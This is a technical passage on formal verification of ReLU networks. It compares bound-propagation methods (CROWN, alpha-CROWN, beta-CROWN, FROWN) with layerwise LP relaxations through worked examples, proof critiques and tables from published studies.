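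Wang and colleagues use such bounds on small fully connected networks that classify MNIST digits. They spend 80% of the time budget tightening some of the intermediate bounds with mixed integer programming before starting branch and bound. They report that the tighter bounds help on these networks. However, the bounds may break the containment condition, and equality with the LP is then no longer guaranteed.

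### How the published proofs treat the two-sided case

In their appendix, Wong and Kolter consider whether a neuron can have weight on both sides of its triangle. They argue that either λ or μ + γ must be zero at the optimum, reasoning that the upper and lower sides cannot both hold with equality unless z lies outside its bounds. This overlooks the triangle's two outer corners, and the LP's solution in the example is at one of them, z₂ = ẑ₂ = 0.1.

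A second derivation in the same appendix covers this case. It treats each triangle as a whole, allows any weight to be passed back from the neuron to its pre-activation, and subtracts the worst error over the triangle from the bound. In the example, passing back a weight of 0 subtracts 0.1 and proves f ≥ −0.1. Passing back −0.5, as the upper line does, subtracts only 0.05 at this neuron but another 0.25 at the neuron a. Wong and Kolter then keep only the weights that minimise the amount subtracted at the neuron itself, which excludes 0 and leads back to the form with slopes.

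The proof in *Beta-CROWN* fails at the step that sets α = γ/(μ + γ). The optimal multipliers in the example pass nothing back to a and b, so all the multipliers of those two neurons can be zero, and the formula then gives 0/0. The formula gives α = 1 for the second-layer neuron, but this slope has no effect because the pass uses that neuron's upper line. The result is at most −0.30 for any choice of slopes for a and b. Corollary 3.2.1, as stated, requires only that l and u are fixed, so this network is a counterexample. The corollary holds if the containment condition is added.

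Lyu and colleagues observed a related problem when the bounds did not all come from one common set of lines (a failure of self-consistency). CROWN and the LP with fixed lines then gave different results.

For example, let f = ReLU(z₂), where z₂ = a − 0.5, a = ReLU(x) and x is in [−1, 1]. Suppose the verifier uses a ≥ 0 to get the intermediate bound z₂ ≥ −0.5, but uses a ≥ x and f ≥ z₂ in the output pass. The output pass gives f ≥ x − 0.5, whose minimum is −1.5. The LP with the same two lower lines also has the constraint z₂ ≥ −0.5, so its value is −0.5. If the verifier had also used a ≥ x for the intermediate bound, that bound would have been −1.5 and both methods would have returned −1.5.

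On this network, the layerwise LP and the best slopes both give 0, even without self-consistency. The LP gives 0 because its triangle includes the constraint ẑ₂ ≥ 0, and the backward pass gives 0 because it can use slope 0 for the second neuron. Self-consistency therefore matters here only when the lines are fixed.

### Splits in branch and bound

Branch and bound resolves an inconclusive bound by dividing the problem into cases. It picks an unstable neuron, splits the domain into z ≥ 0 and z < 0, and computes a lower bound for each subdomain. The neuron is active in the first, so ẑ = z, and inactive in the second, so ẑ = 0. Neither subdomain therefore needs the triangle relaxation for that neuron. If a subdomain's bound is still negative, the search splits another neuron there.

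A split z ≥ 0 acts as an intermediate bound l = 0 that the earlier layers do not imply. The neuron no longer has a triangle relaxation to enforce this bound, so the LP keeps z ≥ 0 as a separate constraint. A plain backward pass uses the split only to choose the exact line for the neuron. It then minimises over the whole input box, including inputs that the split excludes.

Xu and colleagues show the consequence with f = a − b, where a and b are again separate copies of ReLU(x) and x is in [−1, 1]. The true value of f is always 0. Without splits, the LP and the best slopes both give −0.5. Now split the first neuron and consider the subdomain where x ≥ 0. There a = x, and the upper line for b gives

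f ≥ x − (0.5x + 0.5) = 0.5x − 0.5.

With the constraint x ≥ 0, the LP minimum is −0.5, at x = 0. The plain backward pass gives −1, at x = −1, which is outside the subdomain. Optimising slopes cannot improve this bound, because the pass uses no lower line.

Splitting the second neuron as well produces four subdomains. In two of them the neurons have the same state, and f = 0 exactly. The other two are empty, since they require x to be both negative and non-negative. The backward pass doesn't detect this, so it minimises f = x in one and f = −x in the other over the whole box and returns −1 for both. The search takes the lowest bound over all subdomains, which is −1, so it cannot prove f ≥ 0 even though no neurons are left to split.

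Xu and colleagues use this counterexample to prove that branch and bound on ReLU splits is incomplete if its only bounding method is a plain backward pass (Theorem 3.1), meaning that it cannot settle some cases however long it runs. They also state that, once there are splits, the backward pass and the LP are not equivalent even with fixed l and u and optimal slopes. They restore completeness by using an LP solver to detect every empty subdomain that cannot be split further (Theorem 3.2).

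β-CROWN, the method of Wang and colleagues, instead gives each split constraint a multiplier β ≥ 0 and adds −βz to the linear bound for a split z ≥ 0, or +βz for a split z < 0. With the best slopes and β's the bound again equals the LP value, provided the unsplit neurons meet the containment condition; in the example, β = 0.5 changes 0.5x − 0.5 into the constant −0.5.

The same kind of multiplier would also fix the earlier example with bounds of ±0.1. The backward pass gave f ≥ −0.5z₂ − 0.05, and applying z₂ ≤ 0.1 with multiplier 0.5 proves f ≥ −0.1. In both cases, the LP includes constraints on z that the lines through the ReLU alone do not capture, and an additional multiplier brings them into the bound.

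### Slopes shared between objectives

The earlier example, with a = ReLU(x) and x in [−1, 1], showed that sharing one slope between the objectives a and a − x can loosen their bounds. This can make a proof fail. Suppose a classifier's margins over two rival classes are 0.3 + a and 0.3 + a − x. The shared slope must be below 0.3 to prove the first margin positive and above 0.7 to prove the second positive, so no shared slope can prove both.

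Verifiers share slopes to limit the number of variables. Wang and colleagues share them only among the hidden neurons of one layer. They report that Xu and colleagues use the same slopes for all intermediate bounds and the final bound, which leaves only order Ld slopes for L layers of d neurons. For five layers of 100 neurons, ignoring constant factors, there are 250,000 slopes without sharing, 2,500 with Wang and colleagues' scheme, and 500 with Xu and colleagues' scheme.

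If only hidden neurons share slopes, their intermediate bounds may be looser than they would be with separate slopes. The layerwise LP for the output uses the same intermediate bounds, so the output's own slopes can still reach the LP value, though both values may be lower than they would be without sharing. If the output must also use the shared slopes, its bound can fall below even this weaker LP value.

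FROWN, the slope optimiser of Lyu and colleagues, optimises slopes for one neuron at a time on small networks and for groups of neurons on networks with 2,048 neurons per layer. Grouping lets the user trade tightness for speed. On ReLU networks, FROWN's average certified radius was between 0.7% and 16.7% larger than plain CROWN's in eight of the nine combinations of network and norm, and 0.6% smaller in the ninth. Grouping, incomplete optimisation or the random choice of test images could explain the smaller radius, but the averages don't separate these effects.

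### Finding the best slopes

Even with separate slopes and suitable intermediate bounds, the bound equals the LP value only at the best slopes, and an optimiser may stop before it finds them. The running example, with z₂ in [−1.5, 0.5], shows the mildest form of this problem. Its bound is −0.15 − |1.5α − 0.75|, a concave function with a single peak at α = 0.5. Gradient ascent that starts at α = 1 with a step size of 0.1 moves through 0.85 and 0.70 to 0.55, then alternates between 0.40 and 0.55. The best bound it finds is −0.225, below the LP value of −0.15. Shrinking the steps over time would fix this.

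With one hidden layer, the bound is always concave in the slopes, because it is a minimum over inputs of functions that are linear in them. Deeper networks multiply the slopes of different layers together, and concavity can fail. Take the network f = ReLU(a + 0.5), where a = ReLU(x) and x is in [−1, 1], so that z₂ = a + 0.5. CROWN's rule gives the first neuron slope 1 and hence the intermediate bounds −0.5 and 1.5 for z₂. Keep these fixed. With slopes α₁ and α₂ for the two layers, the backward pass gives

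f ≥ α₂(α₁x + 0.5), whose minimum over the box is α₂(0.5 − α₁).

The best choice is α₁ = 0 and α₂ = 1, which gives a bound of 0.5, equal to both the LP value and the true minimum. At α₁ = 1 and α₂ = 0 the bound is 0. It is also 0 halfway between these two points, where a concave function with the same endpoint values would be at least 0.25.

Gradient ascent can also get stuck at the second point. At α₂ = 0, changing α₁ has no effect, and as long as α₁ is above 0.5, increasing α₂ lowers the bound, so no small move raises it and the bound stays at 0. The outcome depends on the starting point. With small steps, ascent from α₁ = 1, α₂ = 1 reaches a bound of 0.5, while ascent from α₁ = 1, α₂ = 0.2 ends at 0. CROWN's rule happens to give the first of these starting points here.

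The LP's dual has no such trap. Write γ₂ for the multiplier on ẑ₂ ≥ z₂ and γ₁ for the one on a ≥ x. The slopes are α₂ = γ₂ and α₁ = γ₁/γ₂, so the bound becomes

0.5γ₂ − γ₁, with 0 ≤ γ₁ ≤ γ₂ ≤ 1.

This is linear in the multipliers. The trap corresponds to γ₁ = γ₂ = 0, where raising γ₂ alone immediately improves the bound. The ratio γ₁/γ₂ is undefined there, so every value of α₁ describes the same dual point. Slopes and multipliers reach the same best bound, but a search over the slopes can stop at points where a search over the multipliers would not.

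The published guarantees of reaching a global optimum are limited. Lyu and colleagues state that their slope optimisation is generally non-convex for networks with more than two layers, counting the output layer. Xu and colleagues note that gradient descent may not reach the global optimum. Wang and colleagues show that the bound is concave in the β's when the slopes and intermediate bounds are fixed. They describe the full problem, which also optimises the variables behind the intermediate bounds, as non-convex. They do prove convergence to the global optimum once every unstable neuron has been split, because no slopes remain and only the β's are left to optimise.

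The optimisation also runs for few steps. Xu and colleagues take 100 gradient steps for the initial bound and only 10 for each later batch of subdomains, and stop early if the bound becomes positive or no longer improves.

Few measurements exist of the gap that remains when optimised slopes and the LP use the same intermediate bounds. Xu and colleagues plot one run of up to 200 iterations, then solve an LP with the optimised intermediate bounds. They describe the LP bound as "slightly tighter" than the backward bound but give no figure. Their method also shares slopes between the hidden neurons and the output, so the difference may come from both this sharing and incomplete optimisation.

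In a related comparison, Lyu and colleagues report average certified radii for CROWN, FROWN and a method that solves an LP with full triangles for every hidden neuron as well as the output. The table covers their ReLU networks where the input region is a box and the LP method finished. "4 × 20" means four layers of 20 neurons, and Drive is Sensorless Drive Diagnosis, a dataset on faults in electric motors.

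| Network | CROWN | FROWN | LP for every neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive, 4 × 20 | 0.2019 | 0.2247 | 0.2269 |
| Drive, 8 × 20 | 0.2094 | 0.2365 | 0.2526 |
| Drive, 12 × 20 | 0.1996 | 0.2496 | 0.2740 |
| MNIST, 5 × 20 | 0.0261 | 0.0278 | 0.0287 |
| MNIST, 20 × 20 | 0.0183 | 0.0240 | 0.0245 |
| MNIST, 5 × 100 | 0.0261 | 0.0276 | 0.0278 |

The intermediate bounds of the two methods differ here because each method computes its own. In theory, perfect optimisation would make them equal. FROWN optimises each neuron separately on these networks, so every neuron in the second layer would reach its LP value. Both methods would then start the third layer with the same intervals, and so on to the output. The differences between the last two columns should therefore come from imperfect optimisation, accumulated over the layers. FROWN achieves between 63% and 91% of the LP method's improvement over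 CROWN.

The data are noisy, however. When Lyu and colleagues measured perturbations of the 5 × 20 MNIST network by Euclidean distance, FROWN's average radius was about 2% larger than the LP method's. This could not happen if the LPs were solved exactly on the same images. They suggest that other anomalies in their results may have arisen because the LP solver did not converge or because the images were chosen at random. Noise of that size could account for most of the gaps in the table, which are between 1% and 3% of FROWN's radius, but it is less likely to explain the gaps of about 7% and 10% on the Drive networks with eight and twelve layers.

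## How can re-optimised intermediate bounds give more than the LP value?

All the comparisons so far used the same l and u for both methods, in which case no choice of slopes can give a bound above the LP value. But a verifier that uses bound propagation can recompute l and u, using better slopes in the passes that produce them. This tightens the intervals, which gives the output pass better upper lines.

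Xu and colleagues jointly optimise the slopes of the hidden passes and the output pass. Their method, which they call optimised LiRPA, is now usually called α-CROWN. Its bounds can be tighter than the LP's, which they describe as counterintuitive because gradient ascent may miss the best slopes and so would be expected to give looser bounds.

### A second slope in the example

In the running example the best output slope and the LP both gave −0.15, with z₂ in [−1.5, 0.5]. The lower limit of −1.5 came from a backward pass that used the line a ≥ x. Let that pass use a ≥ α′x instead, with its own slope α′, separate from the slope α of the output pass. Then

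z₂ ≥ (2α′ − 1)x − 0.5, so l = −0.5 − |2α′ − 1|.

CROWN's slope of 1 gives l = −1.5. A slope of 0.5 cancels x and gives l = −0.5, which is the true minimum of z₂. The upper limit stays at 0.5 because the pass that computes it uses only the upper line of a.

With z₂ in [−0.5, 0.5], the second neuron's upper line changes from 0.25z₂ + 0.375 to 0.5z₂ + 0.25. The output pass becomes

F ≥ 0.6 + z₂ − 0.5z₂ − 0.25 = 0.5z₂ + 0.35 = a − 0.5x + 0.10.

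Substituting a ≥ αx gives F ≥ (α − 0.5)x + 0.10, and the minimum of the right-hand side over the box is 0.10 − |α − 0.5|. Setting α = 0.5 gives F ≥ 0.10. This bound equals the true minimum and proves that F is positive, which the LP value of −0.15 could not do.

Both slopes have to move:

| Slope α′ in the pass for z₂ | Slope α in the output pass | Bound on F |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | −0.90 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
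| 0.5 | 1 | −0.40 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.10 |

They don't have to be optimal, though. With α = 0.5 and t = |2α′ − 1|, the bound is 0.10 − 0.5t/(1 + t), which is positive whenever t is below 0.25. Any α′ between 0.375 and 0.625 is therefore enough for the proof.

An LP rebuilt on the new interval also gives 0.10. It minimises 0.5z₂ + 0.35, and the relaxed first layer keeps z₂ at or above −0.5. The solution is again x = 0, a = 0 and z₂ = −0.5. At that point the upper line in the old LP allowed ẑ₂ = 0.25, although the ReLU outputs 0. This gap came from the constants the old LP started from, and it made the bound looser. The new upper line meets the ReLU exactly at that point, so the gap disappears.

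### Why the LP does not improve its own interval

The old LP's constraints already imply the better lower limit, z₂ ≥ −0.5. Summing a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x gives 2a ≥ x, so z₂ = 2a − x − 0.5 is at least −0.5 at every feasible point. Adding this limit as a constraint would therefore leave the LP value at −0.15.

The missing constraint is the new upper line, ẑ₂ ≤ 0.5z₂ + 0.25. The old constraints do not imply it, because the old solution, z₂ = −0.5 and ẑ₂ = 0.25, satisfies them but violates the new line. The line follows from the shape of the ReLU on the shorter interval, so that interval has to be computed and the line added to the LP before the solver starts.

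Proving the bound of 0.10 takes two sets of dual multipliers. The first set, from the LP that minimises z₂, puts weight 1 on each of the constraints a ≥ 0 and a ≥ x, and proves z₂ ≥ −0.5. The second set, from the rebuilt LP for F, puts weight 0.5 on each of the same two constraints. Each slope is still a ratio of multipliers, but α′ and α come from the duals of different LPs, and the value of the first dual sets the constants of the second LP.

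One could try to merge the two by making l and u variables of the LP. The upper-line constraint, multiplied out, is then

(u − l)ẑ ≤ uz − ul,

which contains products of unknowns. Xu and colleagues give this as the reason an LP solver cannot do what joint optimisation does. The products also make the feasible set non-convex. For instance, fix u = 0.5 and take the points

l = −0.5, z = 0.5, ẑ = 0.5 and l = −1.5, z = −0.5, ẑ = 0.25.

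Both points satisfy the constraint with equality. Their midpoint, l = −1, z = 0, ẑ = 0.375, violates it because the left side is 0.5625 and the right side is 0.5. The midpoint of two feasible points is always feasible in an LP, so this constraint is not linear in l, z and ẑ jointly.

The direction of optimisation is an obstacle as well as the non-linearity. The LP minimises, so if l were another variable, the solver would make it as low as possible, because a wider triangle allows a lower output. Verification requires the opposite, the highest l that is valid for every input in the box, and finding that l is itself a minimisation over the network. The full problem therefore has an outer maximisation over bounds and an inner minimisation over the network's values, which no single LP of the layerwise form can express.

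### How the gradient reaches the hidden passes

Xu and colleagues use automatic differentiation to compute the gradient of the final bound through all the passes, then take gradient steps and clip each slope to [0, 1]. The derivatives are simple enough to write out, and we can use them to explain which hidden bounds matter.

Take an unstable neuron whose backward coefficient A in the output pass is negative. The pass replaces ẑ with the upper line kz + c, where

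k = u/(u − l) and c = −ul/(u − l).

Both numbers change with the interval:

∂k/∂l = u/(u − l)², ∂c/∂l = −u²/(u − l)²

∂k/∂u = −l/(u − l)², ∂c/∂u = l²/(u − l)².

Let B be the final bound on the output. The pass finds B by minimising a linear function over the box. Write z* for the neuron's pre-activation at the input where that minimum occurs, computed with every earlier neuron on the line that the pass chose for it. Then ∂B/∂k = Az* and ∂B/∂c = A, and together with the derivatives above this gives

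∂B/∂l = |A|·u(u − z*)/(u − l)²

∂B/∂u = −|A|·|l|(z* − l)/(u − l)².

When A is negative, raising l or lowering u raises the output bound in proportion to |A|, as long as z* lies strictly between l and u. When A is positive, the pass uses the lower line αz, which contains neither l nor u, so the bound's derivatives with respect to l and u are both zero. Tightening the interval enough to make such a neuron stable wouldn't help either, because the exact lines ẑ = z and ẑ = 0 have slopes 1 and 0, which the pass could already choose for α.

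The signs reverse when z* lies outside the interval. This happened in the earlier network with z₂ = a − b, where z* was 0.5 and u was 0.3, so raising the lower limit from −0.5 to −0.1 made the backward bound worse.

The last link runs from l to the slopes of the pass that produced it. Let A′ᵢ be the coefficient of an earlier neuron i in that pass, and z′ᵢ its pre-activation at the input where that pass finds its own minimum. If A′ᵢ is positive, the pass contains the term A′ᵢα′ᵢzᵢ, so ∂l/∂α′ᵢ = A′ᵢz′ᵢ. If A′ᵢ is negative, the slope has no effect. For positive A′ᵢ the whole chain is

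∂B/∂α′ᵢ = |A|·u(u − z*)/(u − l)² · A′ᵢz′ᵢ.

The pass for u contributes a product of the same kind. Deeper networks have longer chains, because the second layer's upper lines also appear in the passes that bound the third layer. Tightening one interval can therefore tighten every interval after it.

The running example has a single chain. At CROWN's slopes, α = α′ = 1, the output pass finds its minimum at x = −1. The line a = x gives a = −1 there, so z* = −1.5. With A = −1, l = −1.5 and u = 0.5,

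∂B/∂l = 0.5 · 2/4 = 0.25.

The pass for l has A′ = 2 and its minimum is also at x = −1, so ∂l/∂α′ = −2. The product is −0.5, so lowering α′ raises the bound.

If α′ stays at 1 and α changes to 0.5, the bound reaches the LP value of −0.15, and no further change in α can raise it. But z* is now −0.5 for every input, and the derivative of the bound with respect to α′ is 0.125 · (−2) = −0.25. Lowering α′ from 1 to 0.9 therefore raises the bound from −0.15 to about −0.12.

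### Non-convexity and soundness

The running example shows that the joint problem is non-convex. With α held at 0.5, the bound is −0.15 at α′ = 1 and 0.10 at α′ = 0.5. A concave function would be at least −0.025 at the midpoint, α′ = 0.75, but the bound there is about −0.067. The division by u − l causes this. The non-convexity does no harm here, since the bound keeps rising as α′ decreases from 1 to 0.5.

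Non-convexity doesn't affect the validity of the bound. The first hidden layer's intervals don't depend on any slopes. With valid intervals there, any slopes in [0, 1] produce valid intervals for the second layer, which give valid upper lines, and the same argument carries on to the output. An optimiser that stops early or settles in a poor spot returns a looser bound, never a false one. (The formula in which Xu and colleagues define the optimised lower bound prints a minimum over the slopes. It should be a maximum, because a minimum would pick the worst slopes.)

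### Why one hidden layer gains nothing

Xu and colleagues note that the intervals of a hidden layer depend only on slopes in earlier layers. The first hidden layer has no ReLUs before it, so in a network with one hidden layer, the slopes cannot change any l or u, and the best bound they can give is the LP value.

The gain can therefore begin only with the second hidden layer. In the example, the first neuron's interval stays at [−1, 1], and the whole improvement from −0.15 to 0.10 comes from the interval for z₂. No intermediate bound depends on the slopes of the last hidden layer, so they affect only the output pass.

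A second hidden layer doesn't guarantee that re-optimised intermediate bounds will give more than the LP value. In the earlier network f = ReLU(a + 0.5), the coefficient of the second neuron is positive, so the output bound never uses the upper line, which depends on the interval for z₂. The LP value already equals the true minimum of 0.5. Even when the bound does use the upper line, re-optimising gains nothing if CROWN's slopes already give the best intervals.

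### One run of 200 iterations

Xu and colleagues plot a 200-iteration run in which the rebuilt LP ended slightly above the optimised backward bound. They also plot an LP from before the optimisation, which uses intermediate bounds from a fast slope heuristic. This initial LP gives a much tighter output bound than the backward pass with the same heuristic slopes, but once they optimise the slopes, the backward bound "quickly outperforms" it.

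They don't name the network when they discuss the plot. The run shows that the order can occur, but it is weak evidence of how large the gain usually is.

The running example gives the same order with numbers. Their method uses one slope per neuron for every pass, so set α′ = α. The bound on F then simplifies to 0.10 − |2α − 1|, and its gradient at α = 1 is −2. With a step size of 0.02, each step lowers α by 0.04 and raises the bound by 0.08:

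| Steps | α | l for z₂ | Backward bound | LP rebuilt on this l |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | −1.50 | −0.90 | −0.15 |
| 5 | 0.80 | −1.10 | −0.50 | −0.09 |
| 10 | 0.60 | −0.70 | −0.10 | 0.02 |
| 12 | 0.52 | −0.54 | 0.06 | 0.08 |

The backward bound first exceeds the initial LP value at the tenth step and becomes positive at the twelfth. A rebuilt LP is slightly tighter at that point because α = 0.52 isn't quite the best output slope, and the LP doesn't depend on α. The rebuilt LP would have proved the property two steps earlier, but it would have had to be solved. Further steps of the same size would only move α back and forth between 0.48 and 0.52.

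Joint optimisation exceeds an LP's value more easily when the LP uses looser intermediate intervals. Xu and colleagues say that most complete verifiers of the time took their intervals from unoptimised bound propagation or from weaker methods such as interval arithmetic. They expect the LP values from those verifiers to be close to that of their own initial LP or below it. In the example, interval arithmetic gives z₂ in [−1.5, 2.5], which lowers the LP value from −0.15 to −0.525.

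Wang and colleagues later compared LPs that differed only in the source of their intermediate bounds. The LP was much tighter with CROWN's bounds than with those from Wong and Kolter's method, and tighter still with jointly optimised bounds. These results support the same mechanism without relying on the single run. The improvement is limited because each hidden pass is capped by an LP for its own neuron.

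Solving the dual iteratively isn't enough to get this gain. Wang and colleagues discuss a method by Bunel and co-authors that splits the LP into layers and uses multipliers to make the layers agree. At convergence it is as tight as the LP, but Wang and colleagues judge that it can't easily optimise the intermediate bounds at the same time. In backward passes, the intermediate bounds l and u are already functions of slopes, so the same gradient computation covers them.

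### How many slopes there are

Wang and colleagues put the number of fully separate slopes on the order of L²d², which comes from the hidden neurons. Each has one set of slopes for its lower bound and another for its upper bound, so it needs two slopes for every unstable neuron in the layers before it.

One of the networks in their experiments shows what this means in practice. The network, called Base, is a small convolutional classifier for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour images in ten classes. It has 3,172 ReLUs, in layers of 2,048, 1,024 and 100. If all of them were unstable, the counts for one output bound would be:

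| Scheme | Slopes for intermediate bounds | Slopes for the output | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| separate for every hidden neuron | 4,808,704 | 3,172 | 4,811,876 |
| shared within each layer | 10,240 | 3,172 | 13,412 |
| one set for everything | the same 3,172 | the same 3,172 | 3,172 |

The middle row assumes that lower and upper bounds keep separate sets of slopes. The first row includes slopes that have no effect, because a neuron in the second convolutional layer takes input from at most 128 of the 2,048 neurons before it, and the slopes of the others don't change its bounds. Without those, about 880,000 slopes remain. Wang and colleagues use the scheme in the middle row, and Xu and colleagues' method corresponds to the last row.

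When neurons share a slope, its gradient is the sum of the gradients from all the passes that use it. A neuron with a large |A| in the output pass therefore influences the shared slope more than one with a small |A|, and a neuron whose interval doesn't affect the output has no influence. This differs from tightening each hidden bound as much as possible, because the optimiser can leave an unimportant interval loose to improve an important one.

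Even when slopes for the intermediate bounds are shared within a layer, the best jointly optimised bound is never below the value of the LP built on CROWN's intervals. This is because shared slopes can reproduce CROWN's own intermediate bounds, and the output pass, which has separate slopes, can reach the LP value on them. An optimiser that stops early may still return a bound below that value.

With one set of slopes for everything, this guarantee fails. Take x in [−2, 1], a = ReLU(x), z₂ = a − 0.5 and

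F = z₂ − ẑ₂ + a − x,

whose true minimum is −0.5, at x = 0. CROWN's rule gives the first neuron slope 0, which yields the exact interval [−0.5, 0.5] for z₂. The LP on this interval has the value −0.5, and the output pass can match it with slope 2/3. But if the pass for z₂ must also use slope 2/3, its lower limit drops to about −1.83 and the second neuron's upper line becomes looser. The best compromise is a slope of about 0.57, which gives only −0.77. Here joint optimisation with full sharing ends below the very first LP, and separate slopes of 0 and 2/3 would have reached −0.5.

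The schemes also differ in how much computation each gradient step takes, because every update of the hidden slopes requires running the hidden passes again. Wang and colleagues run 20 iterations of Adam, a standard gradient method, with a step size for the slopes that starts at 0.1 and shrinks by 2% each iteration. During branch and bound, they usually compute the intermediate bounds once, before the first split, and then update only those of the neurons they split. This is faster than repeating the hidden passes but gives looser intervals.

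## Which LP is exceeded, and what is the ceiling?

In the running example, joint optimisation raised the bound from the LP value of −0.15 to 0.10. An LP rebuilt on the improved interval also gave 0.10. The LP value therefore depends on where the intermediate bounds come from, even for a fixed network and input box. Salman and colleagues distinguish three procedures. The last column shows the result of each on the running example, using CROWN's slopes wherever a procedure needs preset ones.

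| Procedure | Intermediate bounds | Output bound | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| LP-GREEDY | backward passes with preset slopes | backward pass with preset slopes | −0.90 |
| LP-LAST | backward passes with preset slopes | exact LP | −0.15 |
| LP-ALL | exact LPs for every hidden neuron | exact LP | 0.10 |

Their own experiments use Wong and Kolter's preset slopes, u/(u − l), not CROWN's. On this symmetrical network that slope is 0.5, which happens to be the best in every pass, so all three procedures would give 0.10.

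Joint optimisation exceeds LP-LAST. Xu and colleagues plot their optimised bound next to two LPs that both take their intermediate bounds from backward passes, so the plot does not compare it with LP-ALL. "Tighter than LP" here means tighter than an exact output LP built on looser intermediate bounds.

### Why no slopes exceed LP-ALL

The proof compares the ReLU's triangles for two intervals, one inside the other. Each triangle is the smallest convex set containing the ReLU's graph over its interval, so the shorter interval's triangle lies inside the wider interval's. If the shorter interval makes the neuron stable, its triangle shrinks to a segment of the graph, which also lies inside the wider interval's triangle. In the running example, the chord for [−0.5, 0.5] is lower than the one for [−1.5, 0.5] everywhere on the shorter interval except at z₂ = 0.5, where they meet.

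LP-ALL and any verifier that computes all its bounds by backward passes have the same intervals in the first hidden layer, because the pre-activations there are linear in the input.

Suppose that in every layer up to some point, LP-ALL's intervals lie inside the other verifier's. Its triangles then lie inside the other's triangles, so the relaxed layers of LP-ALL admit no point that the other verifier's relaxed layers exclude. Take a neuron in the next layer. Its backward lower bound is at most the smallest value that z takes over the verifier's own relaxed layers. That value is at most the smallest one over LP-ALL's relaxed layers, since a minimum over fewer points cannot be lower. LP-ALL therefore has the higher lower limit, and the same reasoning applied to −z gives it the lower upper limit. Its interval again lies inside the other one, and the argument carries on to the output:

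backward bound ≤ LP value on the same intervals ≤ LP-ALL value.

The middle term is necessary because tightening an interval can make a backward bound worse, but never an LP value.

The argument holds for any choice of slopes, whether they are separate for each neuron, shared, or different in every pass. It also covers a verifier that keeps the best of several passes, or the better of a pass and interval arithmetic, because each of those intervals contains the LP-ALL interval. It does not cover intervals from mixed integer programming, which need not contain the LP-ALL interval, and it applies only to the unsplit problem.

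Salman and colleagues describe the ordering of their three procedures as natural but do not prove it layer by layer. They call the optimum of the layerwise relaxation a barrier for every method in their framework. *The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) describes optimising over the triangle at every neuron as "the strongest possible algorithm restricted by the convex barrier".

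The bound is no tighter with the dual some verifiers use, which keeps the exact equation ẑ = max(z, 0) and attaches a multiplier to it. Salman and colleagues prove in Theorem 4.2 that, with the same l and u, the best bound from this dual equals the best bound from the dual of the triangle relaxation. Once the multipliers are fixed, the inner minimisation separates into one problem per neuron, each with a linear objective on the ReLU's graph. A linear function has the same minimum on a set as on its convex hull, and the hull of this graph is the triangle.

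The ceiling can be well below the true minimum. In the earlier example, f = a − b, where a and b are copies of the same ReLU, so f is always 0. The only hidden layer has exact intervals, so LP-ALL gives the same lower bound as the LP, −0.5, and no slopes can improve on it.

### Separate slopes reach the ceiling, shared slopes may not

If every hidden bound has its own slopes, the verifier can tune them one layer at a time, as FROWN does on small networks. The best slopes give each neuron the exact range of z over the relaxed earlier layers. This range only just satisfies the containment condition, so the next layer can reach its LP values too. The highest bound with fully separate slopes is therefore the LP-ALL value.

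When neurons share slopes, improving one interval can loosen another. The following network shows what is at stake. Let a = ReLU(x) with x in [−1, 1], and let

z₂ = a − 0.5, z₃ = a − x − 0.5

F = 0.52 − ẑ₂ − wẑ₃.

Both z₂ and z₃ range from −0.5 to 0.5, and the backward passes find both upper limits exactly. If the two passes for the lower limits share the slope α′, then l₂ = −0.5 − α′ and l₃ = −1.5 + α′. The output pass uses only upper lines, so α′ is the only slope that affects F. The true minimum is 0.02 for both w = 1 and w = 0.2.

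| Shared slope α′ | l₂ | l₃ | Bound on F, w = 1 | Bound on F, w = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | −1.5 | −0.230 | −0.030 |
| 0.5 | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.147 | −0.013 |
| 1 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.230 | 0.020 |
| separate slopes, 0 and 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |
| LP-ALL | −0.5 | −0.5 | 0.020 | 0.020 |

With w = 1, the best shared slope is 0.5, and its bound is too low to prove that F is positive. With w = 0.2, a shared slope of 1 gives a bound that reaches the ceiling, so sharing doesn't loosen the bound if the optimiser finds that slope.

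A rule based only on the hidden bounds would not select the best slope, α′ = 1. The widths of the two intervals add up to 3 for every α′, so minimising their sum does not favour any slope. Weighting the widths by 1 and 0.2, the sizes of the output weights, would favour α′ = 0, the worst choice. Slope 1 gives z₂ its loosest interval even though ẑ₂ has the larger weight. This does not loosen the final bound, because the minimum in the output pass is at x = 1, where z₂ is at its upper limit and the chord meets the ReLU whatever l₂ is. At the same input z₃ is −0.5, where the chord touches the ReLU only if l₃ is also −0.5. The gradient of the final bound reflects this difference, which is why tuning for the final objective matters when slopes are shared.

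### How tight LP-ALL is on trained networks

LP-ALL needs a lower and an upper bound for every hidden neuron, each from its own LP. Salman and colleagues estimate about 100,000 LPs for ten images on a network of 10,000 neurons. Solving them one after another, at ten seconds each, would take 11 days. For their full study, they solved around 100 million LPs for networks trained on MNIST and CIFAR-10, using a cluster of 1,000 nodes and more than 22 CPU-years.

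In one experiment, Salman and colleagues bounded the robust error on MNIST. This is the share of test images that the network misclassifies, either as they are or after some change of at most ε to each pixel. An attack gives a lower bound, because every image it succeeds on is really misclassified. A verifier gives an upper bound, because every image that it can't prove safe counts as an error. Salman and colleagues also ran an exact mixed integer solver with a limit of one hour.

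The table gives results for four networks. ADV means the network was trained on attacked images, NOR means it was trained ordinarily, and LPD means it was trained against Wong and Kolter's bound. MLP-A has one hidden layer of 500 neurons, and MLP-B has two hidden layers of 100 neurons each.

| Network | ε | Attack (lower bound) | Exact solver (upper bound) | LP-ALL (upper bound) | LP-GREEDY (upper bound) |
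|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ADV-MLP-B | 0.1 | 15.86% | 34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| ADV-MLP-A | 0.1 | 11.51% | 30.81% | 60.14% | 67.50% |
| NOR-MLP-B | 0.03 | 20.37% | 48.67% | 65.70% | 75.85% |
| LPD-MLP-B | 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |

On ADV-MLP-B, replacing every backward pass with an exact LP (LP-ALL) lowers the certified error by less than 10 percentage points, to 61.59%. The exact solver certifies 34.37% even though it sometimes ran out of time, so at least 27 points of LP-ALL's figure come from robust inputs that it fails to certify. The study predates α-CROWN and doesn't test optimised slopes. But LP-ALL is the ceiling for those slopes, so without splits or outside bounds, no choice of them could certify a robust error below 61.59% on this network.

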